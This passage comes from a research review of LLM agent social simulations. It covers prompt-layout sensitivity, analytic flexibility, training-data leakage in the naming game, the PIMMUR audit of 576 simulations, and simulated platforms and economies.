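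The restored variation also poorly matched the real differences between people. Ahn and colleagues looked at the stable part of a person's answers that is specific to a question, such as liking jazz more than that person's other answers would suggest. GPT-4.1's predictions of this part accounted for 4.31 percentage points of the variance before training and 1.71 after. For a smaller model on another dataset, the figure fell from 5.67 to 0.52.

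A model like this might be good enough for simulating a crowd in which everyone sees everyone, because only the distribution matters there. It would be less suitable for a network in which friends resemble each other, or for a game in which the same person must stay stubborn from round to round. Ahn and colleagues did not test group outcomes, but Park and colleagues' trained model made nearly uniform choices in economic games, which is a bad sign.

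## Sensitivity to wording and design

Most remedies for homogeneity change the prompt or the settings, which can unintentionally alter how the simulated society behaves. Researchers also make many choices that no theory about people settles, such as whether to write a persona as a sentence or a table, or how to order the possible actions in a prompt. If a different choice would have reversed a result, that result reflects the choice more than any social process.

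*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao et al., 2026) divides these choices into two kinds. Representation-level changes give an agent the same information in another form. They shouldn't affect the results, because nothing in the society being modelled corresponds to them. Design-level changes alter what agents are told or how the simulation works, for example its network, its memory or the underlying model. These may legitimately affect the results. If agents in a more segregated network argue less with opponents, that could be a finding about networks.

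Some changes are hard to classify. When a prompt calls defection "exploiting" the other player, Ye and colleagues classify the change as representation-level because the payoffs stay the same, while Bin Tareaf classifies it as design-level because it adds a moral judgment. It is more useful to ask whether a change has a human counterpart. People encounter moral language too, so agents' responses to it may be realistic. Sampling temperature, which Bin Tareaf also classifies as design-level, has no human counterpart.

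### One persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues had pairs of identical agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's persona described a strategic player who wants to maximize its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as bullet points and as a table, and ran 30 games with each. Compared with prose, bullet points lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but the difference was about 1 point with DeepSeek V3.2.

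The same team's follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives slightly revised figures for all the layouts. Cooperation among GPT-5.2 agents was 98.2% with prose and 23.0% with bullet points. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Change of layout | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
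| Prose to bullet points | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullet points to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The prose and the bullet points arguably differ in emphasis as well as layout, because the prose mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the bullet points make "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. But the table repeats the bullet points almost word for word, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more with the table than with the bullet points. Layout alone can therefore have a very large effect on GPT-5.2 and Haiku. Gemini gave the same result with the bullet points and the table, so the rewording is a more likely cause there than layout.

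Other changes mattered less. Switching the history of play between a narrative and a table, with or without summary statistics, changed cooperation among GPT-5.2 agents by at most 6.2 points. A researcher who varied only the format of the history would have concluded that the simulation was robust.

Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark compares representation-level and design-level changes across many small models. Representation-level changes significantly altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and design-level changes in 56 of 111. The first count is probably too low, because most altered versions had only ten runs, enough to detect large shifts but not small ones.

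Some of the eight were very large. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. SILICA also includes a naming game, in which 24 agents meet in random pairs and each proposes one of ten names. A population counts as having formed a convention if nearly all recent pairs match. Phi-3 populations formed one in 90% of runs when the persona was written as a sentence and in none when it was written as a table.

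Bin Tareaf considers sensitivity to content defensible. That is reasonable when a self-interested persona stops agents from cooperating, as it did in two models, but less convincing for some other design-level changes. For example, an instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points, and a researcher might well add that instruction only to improve the answers.

### How a changed reply spreads

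In an agent society, a changed reply enters other agents' memories, and their responses then enter the first agent's memory.

Suppose a new layout directly lowers each agent's chance of cooperating by 10 percentage points, and each agent also changes its cooperation by k points for every point of change in its partner's previous cooperation. If x is the total change when both agents have the new layout, it settles where

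x = −10 + kx, so x = −10 / (1 − k)

This holds when k is between −1 and 1. If agents mostly copy each other and k is 0.8, cooperation has fallen by 10 points after the first round, 18 after the second and 24.4 after the third, and the total fall approaches 50. If agents compensate for each other and k is −0.5, the total fall settles at 6.7 points. Against an opponent that ignores what the agent does, it stays at 10.

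Interaction can also dampen the effect of a change in wording or design. Agents with short memories may lose an altered reply before any of them acts on it. In a large group, unrelated changes in different agents can cancel out, although a new persona layout tends to push every agent on the same model in the same direction. A limit on the outcome also hides differences. For example, agents that already cooperate in every round can't cooperate more.

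To measure this, Ye and colleagues compared games between two agents with games against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the agent's last move. Changing the persona from prose to bullet points moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against the fixed strategies and 75.2 points when the agents played each other. The effect was also larger between agents for Haiku and Gemini, but for DeepSeek it shrank from 10.1 points to 1.3. Changing the persona from prose to a table affected GPT-5.2 more against the fixed strategies (58.9 points) than between agents (1.2 points).

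Differences between the prompts could also explain the last result, which looks like strong damping. In games against a fixed strategy, the prompt described the opponent as following a fixed policy. In games between agents, it described the other player as another model with the same prompt framing. An agent could sensibly exploit a fixed policy and cooperate with a near copy of itself, whatever happens during play.

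Judging by the published numbers, this difference appears to have mattered. Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 agents with the table persona earned 2.00 more points per round than those with the prose persona. An agent earns 5 points for defecting against such an opponent and 3 for cooperating, so the table agents must have defected in practically every round, including the first. When two table agents met, they cooperated in 97% of rounds, so most of them must have cooperated in the first round. Agents have no history to react to in the first round, so at least part of the apparent damping came from the description of the opponent. The same problem could affect the cases of amplification.

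### Who talks to whom

In their second case study, Ye and colleagues simulated 100 social media users with fixed views on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Over 15 rounds, active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours in a network and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Since nobody's view could change, the simulation measured whether agents mostly interacted with those who agreed with them, not whether opinions polarized.

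The researchers varied the network's homophily, the tendency of connected agents to have similar views. They measured assortativity, which is 0 if agents interact without regard to their views and 1 if they interact only within their own group. These are the results for GPT-5.2.

| Homophily of the network | Assortativity of interactions | Interactions within a group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.142 | 46.2% |
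| 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.247 | 54.2% |
| 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.287 | 53.8% |

Ye and colleagues describe this as a shift from mostly cross-group contact to something like an echo chamber, because the share of interactions within a group rises above 50%. The 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If both measures use the same groups, the figures for the least homophilous network imply that random mixing would have produced a share of about 37%, so agents in that network already favoured their own group. The increase in assortativity is better evidence that the network mattered.

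They also varied who occupied the hubs, the positions with the most connections. The share of interactions within a group was 75.9% when supporters of regulation held the hubs and 69.0% when opponents did, while assortativity did not differ significantly. All the hub networks had medium homophily, yet even the lowest share was well above the 54.2% for the medium-homophily network in the table. Some other difference between the two sets of networks must have had a larger effect than who held the hubs.

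Real social networks have homophily and hubs, so these results could limit where a conclusion applies. The layout of a persona has no counterpart in those networks, yet in the follow-up, rewriting GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points to prose lowered assortativity by 0.194. That is more than the difference of 0.145 between the least and most homophilous networks. In matched decisions, the agents took the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but those with prose personas directed more of their replies and reposts at other groups. Prose had the opposite effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash agents, raising the share of interactions within a group by 7.2 points.

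The rewriting removed bullet points and replaced a numerical code for each agent's view with words. Most researchers would still treat the two versions as interchangeable.

### When nothing happens

A null result depends on the prompt as much as a positive one does. Llama 3.1 never formed a convention in SILICA's standard naming game, but it formed one every time when given a self-interested persona. Running the standard version another hundred times would only have given more evidence of how Llama behaves with that prompt.

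A prompt can also push an outcome so close to its maximum that an intervention can barely raise it, as in the simulated group discussions where agents already mentioned nearly every fact. With the prose persona, GPT-5.2 already cooperated so often that a policy meant to encourage cooperation could have raised its cooperation rate by less than 2 points, compared with up to 77 points with the bullet-point persona. A researcher who tested the policy only with the prose persona could dismiss it even if it works.

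Ye and colleagues also found different effects from the same two design changes in two papers. In the first, increasing each agent's chance of being active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5 did not significantly change GPT-5.2's interactions, while doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised assortativity by 0.030. In the second, the activity change raised assortativity by 0.068, and the estimated effect of the longer feed was only 0.001 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.021). The second analysis compared runs that shared a random seed, which can make small effects easier to detect. That could help explain why the activity effect appeared, but not why the feed estimate fell almost to zero.

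A change in design can overturn the explanation for a result even when the result stays the same. In the first version of SILICA's naming game, every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and six models formed a convention within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the benchmark could detect one. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents weren't negotiating at all. When each agent received its own random order, the five of these models with complete records still settled on a shared name but took 75 to 129 interactions, so the common order had hidden some negotiation.

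### Choosing until a result appears

Analytic flexibility is a researcher's freedom to choose among defensible ways of running and analysing a study. Four models, three persona layouts, three temperatures and five wordings of the instructions already make 180 possible versions of a study. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

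Researchers can also choose among many designs when they run experiments with people, but recruiting participants is slow and expensive. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another version of a simulation may take seconds and cost pennies, and that discarded versions leave no trace in the published paper. She tested language models for anchoring, the pull of a number seen earlier on a later estimate, in 2,430 versions of an experiment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could select versions that show consistent anchoring in three models from different families and report those results truthfully, although most of the other versions would not support that conclusion.

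When a researcher picks a lucky result from many small human studies, a larger replication will usually expose it. But if a researcher selects a prompt for its result, the prompt may really produce that effect in the model tested. Anyone who reruns the published code will then find the effect again, though it may disappear when someone rewrites the persona.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much such choices matter for simulated respondents. One of its two studies revisited influential work from 2023 by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to reproduce the relationships between Americans' answers in an election survey, such as the one between church attendance and voting. The strengths of these relationships in the simulated data had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the human data. Cummins tried 66 combinations of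 model, temperature, prompt style and background information on 500 of the respondents. In the 53 that gave usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Researchers can't assume that the best combination for one purpose will suit another. GPT-3.5 Turbo at a high temperature came first on this task, but similar settings did rather badly in Cummins's other study, which tested 252 combinations on two psychological scales. In that study, the combinations that ranked people more accurately on one of the scales tended to estimate the relationship between the scales less accurately.

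Cummins recommends choosing the settings on one part of the human data and testing them on another. In the election survey, the best settings gave a correlation of 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. The data for the two scales came from only 85 people. With the best settings, the error in the estimated correlation between the scales was 0.003 in one half and 0.381 in the other.

Cummins warns that his results may not carry over to simulations of interacting agents, where the relevant choices differ. But those simulations add choices about networks, memory and the order of turns, so there is little reason to expect that they leave researchers less flexibility.

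### Reporting a range

A researcher can report the results of every reasonable version of a simulation instead of only one. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) does this for a published naming game in which 24 agents choose between two letters, M and Q, and earn points for matching. The original study found that populations tended to settle on one of the letters even when individual agents had no initial preference. Downes and colleagues rebuilt the game with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the original study did not use. They made a baseline and six variants that a careful reader might have built from the original paper's main text, changing details such as the memory format and how agents were paired.

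The share of populations that settled on M ranged from 30% to 55% across the seven versions. Each version had only 20 runs, so the estimates were imprecise, with a 95% interval from 18% to 57% for the baseline. Seven repetitions of a single version would vary about this much by chance, so the range gives no evidence that the choices mattered, though it doesn't rule out moderate effects.

Another version omitted the original paper's easily missed instruction that the model predict a player's choice as an outside observer. When the model answered as the player instead, all 20 populations settled on M, about three times faster. That version isn't a reasonable reading of the paper, so its result doesn't belong in the range, but reporting it separately shows that the outcome depends on this instruction.

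Tests of single agents wouldn't have predicted this outcome, which Downes and colleagues found only by simulating the population. Agents that answered as players chose M less often on their first move than the baseline agents did (59% against 68%), and they leaned towards Q after two failed matches.

For a range to be useful, the researcher should state the conclusion, list the equally acceptable alternatives, and say how large a change would undermine the conclusion, all before the results are known. Vaccaro also recommends that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. Representation-level and design-level changes need separate ranges because representation-level changes show how much the result depends on presentation, while design-level changes may show where the conclusion applies.

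An average across layouts can hide this sensitivity. GPT-5.2's mean cooperation across the three persona layouts was about 73%, which is far from the result for any of them. It is more informative to report that cooperation ranged from 23% to 98% depending on the layout. If the conclusion concerns an intervention, the researcher should calculate its effect separately within each version. A layout that raises cooperation equally with and without the intervention leaves the effect unchanged.

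A range covers only the alternatives someone thought to include. SILICA's original changes did not include giving each agent its own list of names, and Bin Tareaf added that test only after reading transcripts.

A result that survives every change may still not describe people, because prompts and models that draw on similar training can share the same error. Ye and colleagues therefore treat agreement with human behaviour as a separate question that needs its own evidence. One of the most robust results in the SILICA benchmark was the models' failure to behave like people in its public goods game. In ten of the eleven models with enough data, no representation-level change produced the decline in contributions seen in people, and in seven of them no design-level change did either.

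## Recall of known experiments and leading instructions

Models can share an error because they were trained on descriptions of the same experiments. Papers and textbooks repeatedly describe the classic games of social science and their results, and a model trained on that text might reproduce a published result without any social process taking place. Contamination is the presence of an experiment, or its result, in a model's training data. Steering is a more direct problem, in which the researcher instructs agents to show the behaviour that the study reports as a finding. Either can make a simulation match human data, and the match can persist when the researcher changes the prompt's layout.

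### The naming game

The naming game, which SILICA also includes, models how a group can agree on a word when nobody is in charge. Members meet in random pairs, propose names, and learn what their partner proposed. The game rewards them for matching their current partner, but not for agreement across the whole group. Groups of people who play it still end up using a single name.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 agents played the naming game with ten letters as the names. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's choice, its partner's choice and the points for each of the agent's last five interactions. It described a game between two players and did not mention a larger population. The code shuffled the list of letters for every agent at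 every interaction, so agents could not match simply by choosing the first one.

Populations of all four models settled on one letter, as did populations of up to 200 agents. Some letters won much more often than others. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias and found it even where individual agents had no measurable preference. In the version with only two letters, Q and M, which Downes and colleagues later rebuilt, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. By their third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

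The bias came from how the agents responded to their memories. Suppose an agent plays Q and sees its partner play M, then plays M and sees its partner play Q. Llama 3.1 chose Q next in 45% of such cases. If we swap the letters in this history, an unbiased agent should choose M in 45% of cases, but Llama 3.1 chose it in 85%. Responses like this make M slightly more common, so agents then meet it more often and succeed with it more often.

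In a third experiment, the researchers started populations in full agreement on one letter and then added committed agents that always used the other. In a similar experiment with people, the group switched once the committed minority reached about 25%. Among the agents, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. Llama 3.1 populations that started in agreement on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

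Ashery and colleagues reported qualitative similarities between their agents and human groups in how conventions formed and how minorities overturned them, although they did not treat the agents as stand-ins for people.

### The objection that agents already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that these results could come from recall. Agents that recognized the game would know how it usually goes, and their choices would look the same as if they had worked out a convention for themselves.

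To test whether models recognize the game, one study gave 14 models the rules without any history of play. It asked each model ten times whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting convergence, though many did so correctly.

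Barrie and Törnberg doubt that researchers can solve this problem without controlling the training data. Replacing the letters with unusual symbols would not hide the structure of the game. A completely new game would avoid recall, but it would have to represent human behaviour worth studying, and researchers would have to show that the agents behave like people in it.

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code makes agents discard all other names after a match, so that repeating the successful one is trivial. This objection seems to concern the theoretical naming game, which Ashery and colleagues plotted next to their own results for comparison, and not the language-model agents. Discarding names is a rule of that game, and the line of code that Barrie and Törnberg cite is in NG_module.py. According to the notes in *AI-norms*, Barrie's copy of the code, that file is one of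 two scripts for generating data from the theoretical model. The language-model agents received their history in the prompt. After an initial success, Llama 3.1 repeated the name 99.4% of the time, whereas a fixed rule would have given 100%.

The original team, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), did not point this out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They defended the rule as a standard part of the naming game and focused mostly on the question of recall.

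One of its arguments is that the models misunderstood the situation. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. Keeping the first name that works makes sense with a single partner, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different names. The models' advice therefore cannot explain why whole populations agreed.

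The published choice probabilities support this argument. After their first interaction, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept a name that had matched, and they switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. If every agent always did this in the two-letter game, an agent using Q and an agent using M would swap letters whenever they met, and the number of agents using each letter would never change. Agreement therefore depends on the exceptions, which in Llama 3.1 vary with the older entries in an agent's memory. A general recollection that one should repeat a successful choice does not include those details.

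The differences between models are also hard to explain by recall. If the agents had been reproducing the human result on committed minorities, the share needed should have been near 25%, but it ranged from 2% to 67%. In a later study by the same group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate populations. Given "her" and "his", populations based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although individual agents had nearly the same initial tendencies in all four models. Some populations settled on the word that their agents had initially disfavoured. Flint and colleagues know of no standard naming-game model that produces such a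 reversal, so the agents can hardly have copied it from a description of one.

The argument from committed minorities is weaker. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that agents following a script would have kept the established convention. But an agent that had learned from its training text to match its recent partners would also give way to a persistent minority. The evidence therefore counts against recall of a particular outcome, but not against recall of a strategy. In their reply, they accept that agents might know from training that repeating a successful choice is sensible, and call this unproblematic. That is reasonable in a study of AI agents, but this knowledge is more of a problem for conclusions about people, because agents that had learned how to coordinate from game theory could converge for reasons that most human groups do not share.

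### Changing the payoffs

The reply also says that recognizing a game does not prove that a model uses what it knows about it, and that whether it does is hard to test conclusively. One way to test this is to change the rules so that the familiar behaviour is no longer the most profitable. Bin Tareaf did this for several of SILICA's games, including the ultimatum game. The ultimatum game is a natural place to look for recall because, in informal tests in early 2024, Flint Ashery's team found that most models said they based their choices in it on the existing literature.

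In the ordinary version, the responder earns nothing by refusing, so accepting any offer earns more. Yet people tend to refuse offers below roughly a third of the sum. In the altered version, refusing gives the responder 40 points out of 100. A responder who wants the most points should refuse anything below 40. Someone who remembers how people usually play would refuse offers up to about 30 and accept 33 or 37. Both would refuse 20 and accept 50, so their choices differ only for offers between about 30 and 40.

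The agents seldom made such offers to one another, and in seven of nine models they never did. Bin Tareaf therefore gave the responders nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, with 20 games for each offer, under both sets of payoffs. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained specially in reasoning, clearly followed the payoffs. It refused offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Bin Tareaf classes two more models as moving in the right direction, because the highest offer they refused rose from 25 to 33 points in one and from 33 to 40 in the other. The highest refused offer fell in two models and stayed the same in three.

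Qwen3-32B is his clearest example of recall. Under the altered payoffs, it refused offers up to 30 points, which matches the human threshold, but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing would have earned it 7 and 3 points more. Recall is a less convincing explanation because Qwen3-32B showed no threshold in the ordinary game, where the published results apply directly. A rough calculation that slightly undervalued refusal would have produced the same choices under the altered payoffs.

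The remaining three models had no identifiable threshold under the altered payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. This pattern reflects neither recall of human behaviour nor calculation, but a reader who saw only the average refusal rate could easily have mistaken it for one or the other.

A change to the prisoner's dilemma gave better evidence of recall. People often defect in the last round, when their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, although it gained nothing by doing so. Three of the ten models for which the comparison was possible showed such an effect. The other seven did not, even though the prisoner's dilemma must be among the most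 widely described games in their training data.

Agents can also agree too easily without remembering any experiment. Before Bin Tareaf shuffled the names in SILICA's naming game, both agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first 20 interactions, in all five of the fastest models with complete records. The code made this more likely because it substituted the first name whenever it could not read an agent's reply.

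Shuffling slowed agreement, but the populations still settled on the same name as before, so the agents shared a preference for the name itself and not just for its position. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, now agreed in only two of three runs. All the models that agreed were still 2 to 28 times faster than the theoretical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions.

Ashery and colleagues had already randomized the order, so their agents cannot have relied on position. They also knew that agents could share preferences, because when they offered the whole alphabet, nearly every agent preferred "A" from the start and populations always chose it. The main experiment used ten letters that did not include "A". Two of the four models showed no significant preference among those ten, yet populations of each still reached agreement.

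### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* shows how widespread these problems may be. In the September 2026 version, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), the researchers audited 576 simulations from 350 papers. The acronym stands for six requirements:

- Profile: agents differ from one another.
- Interaction: they respond to what other agents do, not to statistics that the researcher supplies.
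- Memory: they retain something between rounds.
- Minimal control: the instructions do not prescribe the result.
- Unawareness: the agents cannot tell what the experiment is about.
- Realism: the researchers compare the results with human data, not only with a theoretical model.

Only 14 simulations met all six criteria. Most met the first three, but fewer than half met each of the other three. The auditors left out cases where a paper gave too little information, so the true rates are probably lower.

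To test whether models would be unaware of what a simulation was studying, the auditors showed each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They told each model to disregard the instructions, infer the user's intention and name the social phenomenon under study. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. They recognized about 91% of public goods games and other shared-resource problems, but only 8% of crowd movement simulations.

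This measures what a model can work out when asked directly. The question includes two hints that an agent in the middle of a simulation would not ordinarily get: that a user is studying a social phenomenon, and that the instructions may replicate an experiment. A model can also answer correctly without remembering a study. If the prompt is about whether to believe a news story after talking to friends, the model can infer that the study concerns misinformation, even if it has never read a paper on the subject.

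The auditors report that older models recognized 50.8% of cases in a pilot review, and conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That may be true, but the pilot covered a different set of 39 papers, so the newer models' higher rate could also come from more recognizable experiments. Running the old and new models on the same prompts would separate the two explanations.

To test for steering, the auditors gave the same six models each simulation's instructions and goal, and asked whether the instructions pushed agents towards the desired result. The models flagged 50.6% of cases on average, ranging from 27% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 72% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

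The auditors also compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.49, ranging from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. The two models that agreed best with people flagged 45% and 52% of all cases, so "about half" is a fair summary. But a model's verdict on any particular paper is weak evidence. For example, the models tended to treat personality traits as steering, while the human judges considered them a legitimate way to make agents differ.

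Even people can find it hard to decide whether an instruction steers a simulation. Under the audit's rule, an instruction counts as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported phenomenon would probably disappear. Cross and colleagues' instruction to think about long-term earnings could count, because contributions in their public goods game declined only after they added it. So could Na and colleagues' profiles of how people react to free riding, although those came from records of real players and the tests used games with new rules. Instructions of that kind put a known individual tendency into the simulation, but the group outcome under new rules is still unknown. The audit makes a similar exception for studies that ask how people with a given trait behave together.

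### Five simulations with the problems removed

The auditors then rebuilt five published simulations to meet their requirements.

| Simulation | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents believing the story fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Social balance | Agents inferred who liked whom from conversation | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
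| Telephone game | Removed "as accurately as possible" | Similarity to the original message fell faster, by 0.011 per retelling |
| Herd effect | Discussion replaced a list of others' answers | Agents changed their answers less (odds ratio 1.54) |
| Network growth | Conversation replaced a list of friend counts | No significant change in the distribution of friends |

The fake-news simulation is the clearest example of leading instructions. Its prompt included a sentence telling the agent that people often exhibit confirmation bias and that it should "demonstrate a similar tendency". Without that sentence, the share of believers was 23.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 11.5 to 35.1). The difference was still 16.1 points when the auditors reworded both versions, so the effect was not just due to sensitivity to wording.

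Removing the sentence did not necessarily make the agents more like people. They now often demanded independent verification, and they rejected a false claim about hurricanes at the equator by using knowledge of geography that many people would not have. The auditors' result shows that the instruction caused much of the belief, but it does not show how much belief a realistic simulation would produce, because they did not compare either version with human data on the same stories.

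In the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. A loss of 0.011 in similarity per retelling adds up to about 0.16 over the chain, on a scale where identical messages score 1. The auditors treat the request for accuracy as steering because it hid how much the agents would otherwise distort the message. But a researcher could reasonably give people the same request, and if the human study included it, removing it from the simulation would make the comparison worse. The auditors also found no significant difference (P = 0.079) between chains without the request and chains whose agents had to be as inaccurate as possible, but this is not evidence that the two were alike.

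In the original herd-effect simulation, an agent saw a list of its peers' answers to a multiple-choice question. In the new version, it talked with peers who favoured a particular answer. The odds of an agent changing its answer were 1.54 times as high after seeing the list as after a discussion, which is a moderate difference. If 20% of agents changed their answers after a discussion, about 28% would do so after seeing the list. People encounter both situations, for example when they argue with friends or read star ratings. The original result may therefore hold for visible totals but be weak evidence about conversation.

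The network simulation added agents one at a time, and each newcomer chose a few existing agents as friends. In the original, newcomers saw how many friends each agent already had, and a few agents became hubs with very many friends. Such networks often follow a power law, in which the number of agents with k friends is roughly proportional to k^(−α). A smaller α means more large hubs.

In the new version, newcomers talked to every existing agent and chose friends based on their impressions, without seeing any friend counts. Hubs still appeared. The exponent α was 1.90 in the original and 2.13 in the new version, a difference of 0.23 with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.84. The interval is wide, but the general pattern clearly did not depend on agents seeing who was popular. The cause may have changed, however, because newcomers that all run on the same model may largely agree about who is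 likeable and choose the same friends. That would create hubs even if no agent chose friends for their popularity.

The auditors write that collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse" once simulations meet their requirements, but in most of these results the effect only became smaller. For the five cases, the auditors chose simulations that had publicly released code, broke at least one of the rules on steering and awareness, and were claimed to resemble human behaviour. Because this sample is not random, we cannot use it to estimate what share of the other 571 would change.

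### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Models recognize many experiments, but recognition matters only if it changes how they act. Bin Tareaf separately asked SILICA's models whether they recognized each game. Their answers did not predict how the models responded when he changed the payoffs.

The social-balance simulation gives some evidence on the other side. It tests the psychologist Fritz Heider's idea that people prefer consistent relationships, so that two friends of the same person tend to be friends with each other. The original prompt gave each agent its opinion of a second agent, its opinion of a third, and the second's opinion of the third, then asked whether the agent's opinion of the second would become positive or negative. Every model the auditors tested recognized the experiment from this prompt.

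The auditors also tested each change separately. Adding interaction made almost no difference. Giving agents distinct profiles lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, and the change meant to make them unaware lowered it by 26 points.

That last change disguised the experiment, but it also removed the direct statement of who liked whom. An agent that does not know that two of its friends are enemies has no reason to take sides, whether or not it knows Heider's theory. The 26-point drop could therefore come from missing information as well as from reduced awareness of the experiment.

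The transcripts suggest that missing information is not the whole explanation. With the original prompt, agents often cited Heider's theory by name when they explained their choices. In the new version, agents that were friends with two enemies typically mentioned the tension but kept both friendships, even though they had enough information to restore balance. However, a model's explanation of its choice is not a reliable account of what caused it. Better evidence would come from an experiment that states the relationships in every version and varies only whether the prompt looks like the famous study.

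### People who guess the hypothesis

Experimenters have long had the same problem with human participants. People who work out what a study is about may try to help the researcher or to look good. Psychologists call the cues that prompt this behavior demand characteristics. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study of hypnosis by Martin Orne, in which the effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Barrie and Törnberg mention evidence that economics students are more likely than others to play games as theory predicts, and describe this as a human form of data leakage. In the original naming-game experiment with people, several participants guessed partway through that they no longer had the same partner.

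Awareness of a study's purpose does not by itself disqualify a simulation, or it would disqualify much of experimental psychology too. But with human participants, researchers can use a cover story, ask afterwards what people thought the study was about, and compare those who guessed with those who didn't. Orne's finding depended on having both kinds of participant. If every agent in a simulation runs on the same model, they have all been trained on the same papers, so there may be no unaware group to compare with.

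The auditors suggest using models trained only on historical text. Talkie-13B, for example, is a "vintage" model built without text from after 1930, so its training data cannot describe later experiments. If its agents formed conventions as readily as those of a modern model, recall of the naming game could not be the reason. Such models would be less useful for simulating present-day society, because their training data also leaves out how people have lived since.

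## Simulated platforms, economies and policies

In the naming game, the code rewards the players by a fixed rule, and nobody can cheat, leave or change the rule. Playing it is far simpler than working for a company or using a social network, even for agents that have never read about the game. Researchers who want to give advice about real policies have to simulate institutions, which involve more than conversation.

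An institution's rules apply whether or not people agree with them. A platform can delete a post, and a tax office can take part of a wage. People have something to lose, such as a job or their savings. Power is unequal, and a platform's owner can change what millions of users see. Debts, reputations and old friendships limit what people can do. People also join and leave, so a rule that drives away its opponents can look popular among those who stay.

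A language model can write convincingly about platforms, economies and policies that are not in the simulation. For example, an agent may write that it is worried about losing its job in a simulated economy that has no unemployment. Something counts as simulated only if the code makes it affect what the agent can see or do.

Current simulators differ in how much of society they include. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal social network to test changes to platforms. For *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a much larger system with a city map, a messaging network and an economy.

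| | Larooij and Törnberg's network | AgentSociety |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable rules | Ranking of posts in the feed | Income tax, message filters, account bans |
| Material stakes | None | Wages, prices, savings |
| Unequal power | Popular users appear in more feeds | Firms set wages and prices, and the platform can ban users |
| History | Earlier follows and reposts | Memories, savings, relationships |
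| Entry and exit | None, since users can only post, repost and follow | Bans, but no unemployment or job changes |

### Six repairs to a social network

Larooij and Törnberg based 500 personas on respondents to a large American election survey, and a language model added details such as occupations and hobbies. GPT-4o-mini ran the agents for 10,000 steps, or about 20 turns each. At each step, the code picked an agent at random and showed it ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five heavily reposted ones from other accounts. The agent could repost something, follow someone, or write a post about one of ten news headlines.

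The agents sorted themselves by party. The researchers measured this with the E–I index:

(follows outside the user's group − follows within it) / all follows

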